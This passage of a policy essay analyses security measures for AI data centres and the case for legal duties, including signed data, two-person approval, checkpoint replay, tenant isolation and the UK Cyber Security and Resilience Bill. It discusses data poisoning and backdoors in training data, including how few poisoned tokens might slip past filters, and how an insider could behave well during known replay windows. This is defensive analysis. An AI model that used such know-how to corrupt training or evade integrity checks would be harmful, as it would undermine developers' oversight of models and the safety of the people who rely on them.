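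NIST published Guo and Tomlinson's draft on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It doesn't seem to have issued a revision since. The guidance is voluntary, though Wiley's lawyers expect the final version may appear in government contracts.

Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) reports that ETSI, a European standards body, had published a security specification for AI data centres by early June, although Guo and Tomlinson write that these centres lack established security standards of their own. The specification covers access, isolation between tenants, protected logs and the recovery of training after an attack, and it too concentrates on the computing platform.

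### Measures against insiders

Vetting is meant to keep likely saboteurs out. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of vetting, from basic checks for most staff to interviews with candidates and their referees for roles that involve handling the most valuable models. They doubt that private vetting is enough against a state, and ask whether governments would have to help.

Vetting is least effective against people who become hostile after they are hired. ByteDance's intern was allegedly angry about how the company allocated resources, a grievance no background check could have predicted. According to the NIST catalogue of controls that Thiergart and colleagues build on, conflicts with colleagues and long-running discontent often precede some insider crimes. The catalogue also warns that using personnel records to look for these signs raises privacy concerns.

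A company can't vet every visiting technician in depth. Thiergart and colleagues would let only top-tier staff enter the most sensitive rooms without an escort, and even they could not go in alone. Everyone else would need an escort and would have to leave a record of what they did. Escorting helps only if the escort understands the work, since a software engineer who watches someone service a pump may not recognise a harmful setting.

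Least privilege means giving each person only the access their job requires. The ETSI specification includes this principle and prohibits remote use of "root" accounts, which control everything on a machine. If the engineer in Beijing had been able to delete only his own files, he probably couldn't have erased 89 terabytes of the company's data. Access must also end when the job does. Cisco's former worker still had access five months after resigning. Some people, such as scheduler administrators, will always need broad access, so it makes sense to cap how much any one account can delete in a day.

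Requiring approval from two people covers some of that gap. A system can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can act alone. The extra work seems manageable. ByteDance's staff stopped jobs by hand 9,582 times in three months to change code or data. Reviewing each change for five minutes would take about 800 hours, somewhat less than the working time of two engineers over the same period. The old job can keep running until the reviewer agrees, so the cluster needn't sit idle.

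However, two-person review means more than 100 reviews a day, and reviewers who see so many harmless changes may stop reading them carefully. Two people can also collude, which is why NIST's catalogue suggests rotating the pairs. In an emergency, one person must be able to stop a dangerous machine. It seems best to let one person stop a job but require two to delete its files or restart it with new code, because a needless stop costs perhaps $10,000, whereas a bad restart could cost millions.

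Tamper-evident logs record what each account did and make later changes to the record detectable. Each entry can include a short fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an entry creates a mismatch with the next. NPSA's *Cyber security risks for users* (2023), guidance from the UK's protective-security agency, advises companies to keep logs isolated from other corporate systems. An administrator who can alter a training run should not be able to erase the evidence. Logs don't prevent misuse by themselves, and they don't show who was using an account.

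The operator should also separate building controls from office networks, so that a stolen office password doesn't give anyone control of the chillers. NPSA warns that outside firms often manage this equipment remotely, and that attackers can use their connections to reach the heart of a data centre. The operator can reduce this risk by opening each connection only for an agreed job and closing it afterwards. Network separation doesn't stop a technician from sabotaging a pump by hand, so the operator also needs escorts, alarms that alert someone other than the technician, and enough spare cooling to keep running if one unit is lost.

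### Signed data and protected checkpoints

Developers can detect changes to a file by comparing its hash, a short number computed from its contents, with one recorded earlier. A digital signature also proves who approved that version. SC Media's *AI data security best practices outlined by CISA and partners* reports that US agencies and their foreign partners recommend hashes for stored data, signatures for every approved revision and a record of changes that users can add to but not edit. Thiergart and colleagues go further by proposing that only signed code run on machines with direct access to the most sensitive weights. They would also ban interactive coding on those machines, which would seriously inconvenience researchers, and move experiments to confined machines elsewhere.

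A signature shows only that someone approved a file, so an insider who plants poisoned documents before approval will get them signed along with everything else. Automatic filters can catch some of these documents, and Banerjee and Aarne suggest planting known bad samples to test whether anyone has disabled the filters. But they calculate that even if a filter caught 99% of poisoned text, an attacker would need only 29 million poisoned tokens, or 0.000029% of the training data they assume.

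Checkpoints need protection from the people who run the training. For training data, Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage in which files cannot be changed once written, copies in different places, and regular hash checks. These measures suit checkpoints equally well. NPSA recommends isolated, offline backups of all important data. Someone with no authority over the run should control at least one copy.

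Storage costs depend on how many copies the developer keeps. Suppose each checkpoint takes 5 terabytes and storage costs $20 per terabyte per month. Keeping every half-hourly checkpoint from a 54-day run would take about 13,000 terabytes and cost $259,000 a month. Keeping one a day would take 270 terabytes and cost $5,400 a month. A sensible compromise would be to keep all recent checkpoints and one from each earlier day. Banerjee and Aarne also discuss saving a full record of every training step, but expect this to create major storage bottlenecks.

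### Finding silent corruption sooner

In the earlier loss example, silent corruption on 10,000 chips cost $8.55 million because staff took 14 days to find it. Finding it within a day would reduce the loss to 30 hours of computing, or $750,000. Which measure could detect the corruption that quickly depends on how the insider made the change.

| What the insider changed | Hash check | Replay from signed code and data | Tests of the model's behaviour |
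|---|---|---|---|
| Stored data or a checkpoint, after signing | Finds it | Finds it | May find it |
| The code actually running, so that it differs from the signed version | Misses it | Finds it | May find it |
| Data or code that then passed approval | Misses it | Misses it | May find it |

Hash checks take little compute and can run every day, but they can't verify the weights of a model in training, because those weights change at every step and there is no fixed reference to compare them with.

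In a replay, a separate team repeats a short stretch of training from the signed code and data and compares the result with the developer's checkpoint. A replay can reveal altered code that Meta's comparison between servers would miss, because it starts from the signed version. Banerjee and Aarne consider repeatable training promising, but say it needs more research because two identical runs don't normally give identical results.

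Replaying an hour of training each day on a cluster of the same size would cost $25,000 a day, or $1.35 million over 54 days. It could save $7.8 million of computing, so it would be worth the money only if the chance of such an attack were above about 17%, which seems implausibly high. Replaying ten minutes a day would cost $225,000 over the same period and break even at a chance of about 3%. The team should choose the ten minutes at random, because an insider who knew which minutes would be replayed could behave well during them. These figures exclude the harm that a corrupted model might do to its users, which could justify much more checking.

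Logs may save money even when they don't speed up detection. Suppose the corruption began on day 20 and staff found it on day 34. If the logs show when it began, the developer can return to the checkpoint from day 20 and lose $8.55 million. If nobody can date the corruption, the only safe choice may be to start again, which would cost $20.55 million.

Someone who planted a backdoor in approved data would escape all of these checks unless a test happened to contain the trigger. This is the hardest case, and the best defence is probably to control carefully who can add data.

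### Measures against tenants

Giving each customer separate hardware removes most of the ways tenants can attack one another through a shared machine. It also costs more, since a customer who needs a quarter of a GPU must pay for a whole one. Running containers inside virtual machines is cheaper and adds a second barrier if an attacker escapes the container.

Confidential computing adds protection, but less against a technician who can open the server. Thiergart and colleagues point out that commercial designs don't try to resist physical attacks, and that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips confidential computing still depends on a protected area of the server's CPU.

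The limits described earlier on chips' power draw work only where the provider controls the chips' settings. A landlord that rents out bare space has to write the limit into the lease instead, meter each hall separately and install batteries. Ordinary meters would miss power swings as fast as those in the Bit2Watt experiments.

Before re-renting a machine, the provider should also wipe its memory and disks, replace its passwords, reinstall the firmware from a signed copy and check that the machine starts with exactly that version. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the next customer may be able to read data left in GPU memory, and that a bare-metal customer may be able to plant malicious firmware that survives a new operating system and even a new disk.

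If checking the firmware between customers takes an hour, an eight-GPU server loses about $20 of rental income. That is trivial after a 90-day contract, but the check would double the machine time needed for a one-hour rental. Providers could reserve bare metal for longer contracts and give short-term customers virtual machines, which allow less direct access to the firmware. A check that covers only the main board would miss the firmware in network cards and storage controllers.

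Finally, the provider must be able to suspend a tenant without causing new damage. Abruptly stopping a 20 MW job could disturb the power supply. If the tenant is attacking outsiders, the provider can end the attack immediately by cutting the tenant's internet connection, then reduce its power by 1 MW a minute over 20 minutes. If the tenant is disturbing the power supply, the provider must immediately cap the power its chips draw and use batteries to absorb the change.

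The provider should save the customer's work and preserve the logs before wiping anything. An innocent customer can then resume from a checkpoint, and investigators still have evidence if the customer was guilty. The contract should allow all this in advance so that the provider doesn't have to negotiate during an attack.

### Detection, recovery and reporting

Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring how customers use the machines, who opens data and models, and which programs communicate with one another. NPSA advises that the team interpreting the alarms include people who know the network, people who understand current threats and people who know the business. In an AI data centre, I would add someone who understands training and someone who understands cooling, since a problem in one may cause a fault in the other.

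Recovery plans need rehearsal because a backup that nobody has restored may not work. If the cluster costs $25,000 an hour, cutting recovery from six hours to two saves $100,000 per incident. A six-hour drill on the whole cluster would cost $150,000, but a developer could practise restoring an offline checkpoint during a few of a training run's planned interruptions, of which the Llama 3 run had 47. Drills on a small part of the cluster are cheaper but give recovery times that are too short, since large clusters take longer to reconnect.

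Faster recovery can also make sabotage worse if nobody investigates the cause of the fault. Guo and Tomlinson describe a technique that recomputes only the part of a training step that a fault destroyed. This works very well when a chip has failed, but if an insider has altered the code, the technique will repeat the altered calculation.

Incident reporting matters because each party sees only part of an attack. A tenant may notice strange results without knowing that a technician entered the server hall, while the operator has the entry records but can't see the model. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. "SI", short for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants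 wanted contracts to specify when suppliers must report incidents and what each supplier must do. They also noted that incidents are hard to reproduce because AI systems' outputs vary, which is a reason to preserve evidence early.

Official guidance is still incomplete. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to cover incidents involving training data, models and their supporting infrastructure. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes ten voluntary practices that address AI agents acting without instruction, not insiders or hostile tenants.

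The burden of protective measures may hinder their adoption more than a lack of guidance does. Banerjee and Aarne warn that many integrity measures slow engineers down enough to discourage companies from adopting them. Daily hash checks, prompt removal of old accounts and a protected daily checkpoint are practical for almost any developer, whereas separate hardware and frequent replays make sense mainly where an attack would be very damaging.

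| Scenario | Measure | Responsible party | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider sabotage | Vetting and escorts | Each employer; the operator for visitors | People change, and escorts may not understand the work |
| Insider sabotage | Least privilege and two-person approval | Compute provider; tenant for its own staff | Broad access for some jobs, careless review, collusion |
| Insider sabotage | Separate network for building controls | Operator | A technician beside the equipment |
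| Insider sabotage | Signed code and data, with replays | Tenant that trains the model | Harmful material that passed approval |
| Insider sabotage | Protected checkpoints | Tenant and compute provider | Corruption that began before the oldest copy |
| Tenant attacks the facility or other tenants | Separate hardware or virtual machines | Compute provider | Higher cost; unknown flaws in shared systems |
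| Tenant attacks the facility or other tenants | Power limits, meters and batteries | Operator and compute provider | Swings too fast for ordinary meters |
| Tenant attacks the facility or other tenants | Clean hand-over of machines | Compute provider | Firmware that the check doesn't cover |
| Tenant uses the compute against third parties | Customer identity checks and traffic monitoring | Compute provider | Small rentals and stolen accounts |
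| Tenant uses the compute against third parties | Rapid, staged suspension | Compute provider; operator where it rents out bare space | Harm already done, or a model already copied elsewhere |
| All three | Isolated logs, rehearsed recovery and agreed incident reports | Operator, compute provider and tenants | Attacks that look like ordinary faults or normal use |

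## The argument for making protection a legal duty

A company could adopt most of these protective measures tomorrow without any law that requires them. The argument for compulsion has four premises:

1. Sabotage and malicious rental are credible, and the harm could be large.
2. Much of the harm falls on people other than the operator.
3. Operators and compute providers can reduce the risk at reasonable cost.
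4. Contracts, insurance and reputation don't make them do enough.

If all four are true, the law should require protection. Someone who accepts the first two may still reasonably reject the third or fourth.

The UK government has published a good deal of evidence on each premise. *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023) is a consultation by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) is DSIT's impact assessment for the Bill that followed. Both cover data centres in general, so their figures need care when applied to AI data centres.

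### What the loss of a data centre can do

In July 2022, two data centres that served Guy's and St Thomas', a hospital trust in London, failed in a heatwave. According to DSIT's impact assessment, the failure took down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals, caused widespread disruption to patient care, and led the trust to spend an unplanned £1.4 million on technology services. Because no attack was involved, the case shows how much harm an outage can do but not how likely an insider or a tenant is to cause one. It also suggests that a second site is a poor backup if the same event can disable both.

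The assessment's other main example was a deliberate attack on Synnovis, a company that runs pathology tests for the National Health Service. In June 2024, criminals hit it with ransomware, which locks a victim's systems until the victim pays. Hospitals postponed more than 11,000 appointments and procedures. Synnovis isn't a data centre, but the case shows that an attack on a supplier few patients have heard of can disrupt their treatment.

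An AI data centre could do similar harm only if people depend on it in a similar way. A hospital that uses a hosted model to draft letters can go back to typing them during an outage. The outage would be much more serious if the hospital relied on the model to decide which scans a doctor should see first.

Part of the first premise is that the scenarios are credible. The obvious objection is that public records are too sparse to show how often they happen, and official reporting has helped little so far. Under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations, the UK's cyber security law for essential services, organisations reported 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021. DSIT attributes these low numbers to an overly narrow definition of "significant incident".

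In the consultation, DSIT appeals to the precautionary principle, under which the government may treat a risk as likely enough to act on if its impact could be very large and its likelihood is unknown. This is a weaker argument for expensive measures than for cheap ones, because it would justify spending almost any amount on any frightening possibility. It best supports a duty to report incidents, which would be cheap and would produce some of the missing data on likelihood. The impact assessment expects a data centre operator to file about 16 reports a year, each taking £89 of staff time, for a total of roughly £1,400. Having staff available at weekends to meet the deadlines would cost the average regulated firm about £9,000 more.

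Another reply to the objection about thin data is that many of the measures also protect against accidents, which are much better documented. Spare cooling limits the damage from sabotage and helps in a heatwave too, and a checkpoint that no single employee can delete will also survive a careless command. The consultation's model assumes around 20 data centre outages a year, excluding very small ones. Across the 250 to 400 UK colocation sites (data centres that house several customers' equipment), that is about a 5–8% chance per site each year, though most of these outages lasted less than an hour. The argument for spare cooling therefore doesn't depend on how common sabotage is, but the argument for deeper background checks does.

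### Who bears the loss

DSIT's estimates of outage costs only weakly support the second premise. In its consultation, DSIT estimates that outages cost the data centre industry low single-digit billions of pounds a year, and that customers lost about £0.7 billion in productivity in 2019. If both figures were right, the industry would bear most of the loss and would already have a strong reason to prevent it.

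Neither figure is reliable, as DSIT largely admits. Even £1 billion would be more than a fifth of the colocation sector's estimated 2021 revenue of £4.6 billion. It would mean £50 million for each of the 20 outages, which is hard to believe if most were over within the hour. The customers' figure is based on the assumption that data centres cause half of all cloud outages, and it includes only lost productivity. DSIT expects customers to lose much more in a long outage or one that affects many sites. About 90% of UK colocation capacity is around London, so a single regional event could affect much of it.

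Synnovis is a useful test of the premise because the attack also hurt the company itself, costing it an estimated £32.7 million, more than seven times its 2023 profit. The company had plenty of reason to avoid such a loss, but the attack still succeeded. The estimate does not include the effects on patients whose operations were delayed.

The share of the harm that falls on outsiders varies a great deal between the scenarios. The second premise is strongest when a tenant uses rented chips to break into a bank, because the bank and its customers bear nearly all the loss. It is weaker when a tenant trips the building's power, because the operator then has to repair its own equipment and explain the outage to all its other tenants.

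### Training sites and serving sites

The premise is weakest for a site that only trains models. In the earlier example, a week without cooling wasted $4.2 million of computing on a 10,000-chip cluster, and the developer would bear most of that loss. The public might wait longer for a better model but would still have the existing ones, including those of the developer's rivals. It is hard to see why the law should protect a developer from this kind of delay if it is willing to run the risk.

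Sabotage at a training site can still hurt the public if a corrupted model is deployed or a sudden shutdown disturbs the electricity grid. A tenant can also use chips meant for training to attack outsiders.

Losing a serving site harms users at once, unless they can switch to another service or the model's owner has spare capacity elsewhere.

Sites that train models and sites that run services should therefore have different legal duties. Both should have to protect the integrity of models, avoid shocks to the grid and deal with malicious tenants. But a duty to keep running, or to recover within a fixed time, makes much more sense for a service that hospitals or banks rely on than for a training run. Many sites do both kinds of work or could switch between them, so the regulator would need up-to-date information on what each site is used for.

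### A measure that pays for society but not for the operator

The first three premises can be combined in a simple calculation:

value of a measure = reduction in the yearly chance of an incident × loss if it happens

Suppose a security measure costs £1 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident by 2 percentage points. The incident would cost society £100 million, including £10 million for the operator. The measure is worth £200,000 a year to the operator and £2 million a year to society. An operator that considers only its own accounts will not buy it, although society would gain a net £1 million a year.

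| Cut in the yearly chance | Worth to the operator | Worth to society | Result at a cost of £1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | £50,000 | £500,000 | Society loses £500,000 |
| 1 point | £100,000 | £1 million | Society breaks even |
| 2 points | £200,000 | £2 million | Society gains £1 million, but the operator won't pay |
| 10 points | £1 million | £10 million | The operator breaks even |

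If the measure cuts the chance by only 0.5 points, society gets £500,000 of protection for £1 million, and a law requiring it would make the country poorer. Compulsion helps only when the reduction is between 1 and 10 points. Below 1 point the measure costs society more than it saves, and above 10 the operator has its own reason to buy it.

A measure also can't cut a risk by more than the risk itself. If the yearly chance of a serious incident is 0.5%, even perfect protection is worth only £500,000. The thin incident data therefore matters a great deal, because two people who agree about everything else can disagree about the law if one thinks serious sabotage happens at one site in 50 each year and the other thinks it happens at one in 200. The size of the loss matters just as much. If the loss were £400 million, the measure that cuts the yearly risk by 0.5 percentage points would be worth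 twice its cost.

### What protection costs and what it buys

DSIT's assessment estimates that the Bill would cost data centres £149 million over ten years, with a range of £118 million to £214 million. Incident reporting is counted separately. The estimate assumes 64 operators at the start. Each would pay about £117,000 once, nearly all for physical security, and then about £191,000 a year, nearly all for security staff. At $1.30 to the pound, the yearly sum would cover about ten hours' rental of the 10,000-chip cluster. For a company with a cluster of that size, the third premise seems to hold.

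However, these figures probably understate what an AI data centre would need to spend. DSIT took them from a survey of organisations already under the NIS Regulations, in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Replaying ten minutes of training a day, one of the few ways to detect altered training code, would cost $225,000 over a 54-day run, nearly as much as DSIT allows for a whole year's extra security. A legal duty that dealt thoroughly with silent corruption would therefore probably be expensive.

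DSIT puts no monetary value on the Bill's benefits because it can't tell how many attacks the Bill would prevent. A 2022 review of the existing regulations found too little evidence to say how many incidents they had prevented. DSIT calculates a break-even point instead. Compliance would cost data centres and managed service providers (companies that run other organisations' IT) about £120 million a year in total. The consultancy KPMG estimates that a cyber attack costs a large company in the information sector £1.1 million. The Bill would therefore pay for itself if it prevented 109 attacks a year among about 850 firms, or one for every eight firms.

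Most of those firms are managed service providers. For data centres alone, £149 million over ten years is roughly £15 million a year, so the 64 operators would together have to avoid about 14 attacks a year. That is one per operator every four or five years, which seems a lot for an industry with so few known attacks.

But KPMG's £1.1 million covers only the attacked company's own loss. The calculation therefore shows only whether firms would gain from the duty, and if they would, there is less need to compel them. The argument for a law depends on the losses to everyone else. If these made the total loss ten times as large, as in the worked example, the Bill would break even at 11 avoided attacks a year. DSIT's other comparison, that one attack on every newly regulated business would cost £943 million, far more than the yearly cost of compliance, is of little use because it assumes that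 every firm would otherwise be attacked and that the duty would stop every attack.

Critics also doubt that complying with security rules makes an organisation secure. Richard Holland, a security adviser with more than 25 years' experience, told the parliamentary committee on the Bill that organisations often pass audits and still fail to detect an attack or recover from it (*Written evidence submitted by Richard Holland*). He describes firms that keep the required logs but never read them, and others that set recovery times without checking whether they can meet them. His evidence is professional experience rather than measurement, but it fits the earlier point that a backup may not work if nobody has tried restoring it.

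The objection is a good reason to write the duty around practical tests. A regulator could ask a developer to restore a protected checkpoint while an inspector watches, or ask a provider to suspend a test account at a weekend. These tests would be harder to pass with paperwork alone. They also need inspectors who understand the technology, and Holland warns that the Bill underestimates how much capacity regulators will need. The impact assessment supports that worry, since it puts the cost of supervision at £1,411 a year per firm, or about £90,000 for all 64 data centre operators, which would pay for perhaps one experienced engineer.

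Small firms can reasonably complain about the cost, since DSIT's estimate of £191,000 a year doesn't vary with size. The 2023 consultation suggests that the smallest 150 or so operators shared about £300 million of revenue in 2021, an average of £2 million each. The duty would cost nearly a tenth of that. Later research for DSIT found only 68 operators in total, so the true average may be higher, but the cost would still be heavy for some.

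The usual remedy is to exempt small sites. Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026) records that the committee heard in February that the Bill's size thresholds would capture the data centres whose disruption could do most harm and spare smaller operators. DSIT preferred a general threshold of 1 MW, which would cover 182 of the 224 sites it knew of. It rejected 0.5 MW as too heavy-handed.

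Electrical capacity is a better measure of size than the number of employees. DSIT found staff numbers for 49 of the operators that would be covered, and 21 of them had fewer than 50 employees. Many belong to much larger groups, often American technology companies. The 60 MW site in Texas described earlier is expected to have 24 permanent staff, so a company that ran only that site would count as a small business despite its billion-dollar lease. An exemption based on headcount would exclude some of the most important sites from the duty.

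### Why operators might not do enough by themselves

In the consultation, DSIT accepts that commercial pressure often produces high standards. Voluntary reviews of a sample of UK data centres found generally good security, but also inconsistencies and gaps. The reviews may well overstate the industry's security, because operators with weak security had little reason to volunteer.

DSIT had also asked for views in 2022. Operators and cloud companies said they had largely dealt with the risks, mainly because their customers' contracts required it. They generally wanted voluntary measures or no intervention. Research institutions and consultancies were less confident and favoured stronger rules. Neither group is neutral, since operators would pay to comply with regulation and some consultancies would presumably earn money from it.

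Contracts can work well when the people at risk are the operator's customers. Suppose tenants would bear £60 million of the £100 million loss in the worked example, and outsiders £30 million. The 2-point measure is then worth £1.4 million a year to the operator and its tenants together, so they could agree to pay for it without any law. If the tenants' and outsiders' shares were reversed, the measure would be worth only £800,000 a year to the operator and tenants, and they would be unlikely to reach a deal, even though it would still be worth £2 million a year to society. Contracts therefore fail most clearly when a tenant attacks third parties, who have no contract with anyone at the data centre.

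The number of tenants also affects whether they demand better protection. A developer that leases a whole site, as Anthropic reportedly did at Colossus 1, has the money and bargaining power to insist on it. But if 60 tenants would each lose £1 million, the measure is worth £20,000 a year to each of them, and each would prefer the others to pay.

Contracts also leave out some of the worst events. The consultation warns that operators may treat any risk above a certain level as force majeure, an event beyond their control for which they aren't liable, and decide it isn't worth guarding against. They may also wait for customers to ask for a particular safeguard instead of assessing the risk themselves, but a customer who can't inspect the building may not know what to ask for.

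Reputation has a similar weakness, because failures damage it only when they become public. The impact assessment argues that operators have little reason to reveal their weaknesses or outages while their competitors stay silent. ByteDance confirmed its intern's dismissal only after rumours had spread.

Insurance could in principle do better. An insurer might charge less to a site with protected backups and more to one that gives every engineer full access. To set those prices, the insurer needs to know how often attacks happen and which measures prevent them, and this information hardly exists. A policy may cover only the operator's own losses and legal liability, so harm to outsiders who can't win compensation in court doesn't affect the premium. An operator with generous cover also has less to fear from an incident.

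All of this makes the fourth premise plausible, but the support for it is mostly reasoning. RPC's *Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* (2025) is an opinion by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews the quality of impact assessments. The committee found DSIT's first assessment not fit for purpose because DSIT hadn't properly justified rejecting the alternatives. It passed a revised version but still asked for evidence to support the claims about market failure. The final assessment, published four months later, describes these failures at length but hardly measures them. It reports that only 12% of British businesses had heard of two government security schemes, but this is weak evidence about data centre operators, who are specialists and probably know the schemes well.

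DSIT's case for the duty is also hard to reconcile with its expectation that the burden on small operators will be minimal. It expects this because the industry says it already meets the relevant standards. If it does, the duty will cost little but won't improve security much, and if it doesn't, the duty could achieve more but would cost more. The most charitable reading is that most operators are careful, and the duty would mainly help to find the few that aren't and check the others' claims, although DSIT doesn't know how many are careless.

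Opponents add that data centres already face plenty of rules. Banks and other regulated customers pass their own security obligations on to suppliers, and many operators hold several certificates. DSIT replies that rules aimed at particular customers are only partial, because they don't cover the combined risk to everyone who depends on the same building. That seems right, but the duplication is still a burden. Holland reports that security teams can spend more time matching one framework's requirements to another's than improving their defences.

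The consultation suggests "earned recognition", under which a regulator would accept existing certificates as evidence. This would reduce paperwork but could worsen the problem of compliance without security, because it relies on the kind of certificates Holland distrusts. A regulator could accept them for routine matters, such as door locks and password rules, and run its own tests of recovery, tenant isolation and model integrity.

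### Who should carry the duty

Some data centre operators argue that the main cyber risk lies in customers' servers and software, which operators don't control. This argument can be extended to AI by saying that an operator could do nothing to stop an insider at a developer from corrupting a training run, because the developer controls the data and the code and employs the insider.

This objection concerns the third premise, because a party can reduce a risk at reasonable cost only if it controls the thing at risk. The objection holds for corrupted training runs, but not for power and cooling, which no tenant can protect, or for the isolation between tenants, which only the compute provider can enforce. A duty on the operator alone would not cover silent corruption, and a duty on the developer alone would not cover a technician who sabotages a pump.

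The law could therefore divide the duty according to control. The operator would answer for the building, the compute provider for shared machines and customer checks, and the developer for its staff, data and checkpoints. Respondents to the 2022 call for views warned that such "shared responsibility" can give customers a false sense of security when nobody defines it clearly. To prevent this, the law could require the parties to write down who does what. Any task they leave out would fall to the operator or the compute provider.

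Dividing the duty also has drawbacks, because three organisations must comply instead of one, and each may blame the other two when a regulator investigates a failure. The problem is worst at sites like the one in Hunt County, where separate companies build the site, own the chips and train the models, and it disappears where one company does all three.

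## The UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill tested against the scenarios

The Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill would amend the NIS Regulations of 2018 to bring UK data centres under cyber security regulation for the first time. Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025) reports that the government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025. Since then, the department that wrote it has ceased to exist and the government has proposed 64 amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*.

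At the start of December 2026, the Bill was not yet law. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November and that the Lords were due to return to the Bill on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the text, so some details may still change.

### Which data centres the Bill covers

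The Bill applies to data centres with a rated IT load of at least 1 MW, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*. The threshold is 10 MW for an "enterprise" data centre, which serves only its owner's IT needs. Foreign operators have the same duties as British ones if they provide the service in the UK.

These thresholds are low by AI standards. The figures reported for Colossus 1 work out at about 1.4 kW per GPU. At that rate, 1 MW supplies roughly 700 GPUs and 10 MW roughly 7,000. The lower threshold is close to the limit of about 750 H100s in the US remote-access rule.

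Whether the Bill covers a site between 1 and 10 MW depends on who uses it. A developer that trained its own models on 5,000 GPUs, which need about 7 MW, would have no duties under the data centre rules, but it presumably would if it rented one hall to another company. Exempting the developer seems reasonable for training, where it bears most of the loss from an interruption, but less so if it runs a public chatbot from the same building. Many outsiders may then rely on machines that arguably meet only their owner's needs.

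The Bill's definition of a "data centre service" includes the building and its electricity, cooling and security systems, which the NIST draft left out. The Bill therefore deals much more directly with the technician who services the chillers.

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, would supervise data centres, although Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* explains that it would share formal authority with the Secretary of State. Compute providers may have a second regulator, the Information Commission, which also regulates data protection. It supervises "cloud computing services", which the NIS Regulations already cover and which generally include renting out computing.

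A company that rents out machines in its own building could therefore owe similar duties to two regulators. Microsoft wants the Bill to exclude data centres that exist only to deliver another regulated service. The exclusion would reduce duplication, but it could leave the Information Commission responsible for chillers and switchgear at some of the largest sites. The Commission would then need engineers who understand that equipment.

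### What regulated companies would have to do

The central duty comes from the existing Regulations. A regulated organisation must take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to manage risks to the security of its network and information systems, as Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament* explains. This wording is flexible enough for Ofcom to expect a large AI site to require two people's approval before anyone deletes a checkpoint, and to ask much less of a 1 MW site. The explanatory notes to the original Bill (UK Parliament, 2025) list further clauses on guidance, powers to demand information and financial penalties. Operators won't know exactly what the duty requires of them until that guidance exists.

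UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. Under it, a company that met a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 for information security, would count as having met the matching legal duty unless the regulator had reasonable grounds to think otherwise. This resembles the "earned recognition" in the government's 2023 consultation and shares its weakness of relying on certificates. The regulator's right to disagree helps only if the regulator runs its own tests.

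The Bill also shortens the time for reporting incidents. A regulated company would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a qualifying incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Both would go to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber attacks. At present companies have 72 hours to report, and they have to report only events that have actually harmed the security of their systems.

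Law firms disagree about whether companies must also tell their customers. One of the Mondaq briefings says that UK law doesn't require it, but Hunton and Business Quarter say the Bill would. Business Quarter's account is probably the better guide because it is recent and specific. After filing the full report, data centre operators, cloud companies and managed service providers would have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed, tell them what had happened and keep them informed.

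A 72-hour wait for notice could be slow for a developer in the middle of a training run. If an intruder may have altered the developer's files and the provider takes the full 72 hours to say so, the developer could use $1.8 million of computing on a 10,000-chip cluster to train a model it later has to discard. Tenants would be wise to insist on faster notice in their contracts.

According to Hunton, the Bill would also let the Technology Secretary instruct regulators and the companies they supervise to respond to a national security threat with specific, proportionate measures, such as closer monitoring or separating high-risk networks.

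### Insider sabotage under the Bill

Suppose a technician deliberately disables the cooling at a 60 MW site that several companies share. The Bill deals with this case well. It defines an "incident" as an event that has, or could have, an adverse effect on the operation or security of network and information systems, and overheating servers clearly meet that test. The operator would have to report to Ofcom and warn its tenants. It should already have taken proportionate measures against the risk, perhaps including escorts and spare cooling. Most of DSIT's cost estimate for the Bill is for physical security and guards, so the government evidently means to cover more than computer intrusions.

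The definition depends on an event's effect, so the operator needn't establish whether the failure was sabotage before reporting it. This is useful because deliberate faults can look much like accidental ones. A series of reports might reveal a pattern that nobody noticed at a single site.

The Bill is much weaker when the insider works for a tenant. If an engineer at an AI developer stops the company's training run in rented space, the operator's service continues without a fault. The developer loses money, but renting machines alone doesn't make it a regulated company, so it seems that nobody would have to report the sabotage. The result would be different if an administrator at the compute provider deleted a customer's files, because the incident would have affected the provider's own cloud service.

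Silent corruption is harder to classify. A developer that owns a 50 MW site would be a regulated operator, and security in this area of law includes the integrity of stored data. If one of its engineers secretly altered its model's weights, Ofcom could plausibly call that an incident. The developer might reply that its "data centre service" was housing and running the equipment, all of which worked normally. If the developer rented its machines instead of owning the site, Ofcom could not even argue that the alteration was an incident.

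Regulators could also impose duties on some developers by designating them as "critical suppliers". They could do this if a developer supplied a regulated organisation directly and an incident in its systems could seriously disrupt an essential service. A developer whose model helps a hospital decide which scans are urgent might qualify, and would then have to meet security standards. But the regulator would have to identify the developer before anything went wrong, and a developer that supplies the hospital through another software company might not count as a direct supplier.

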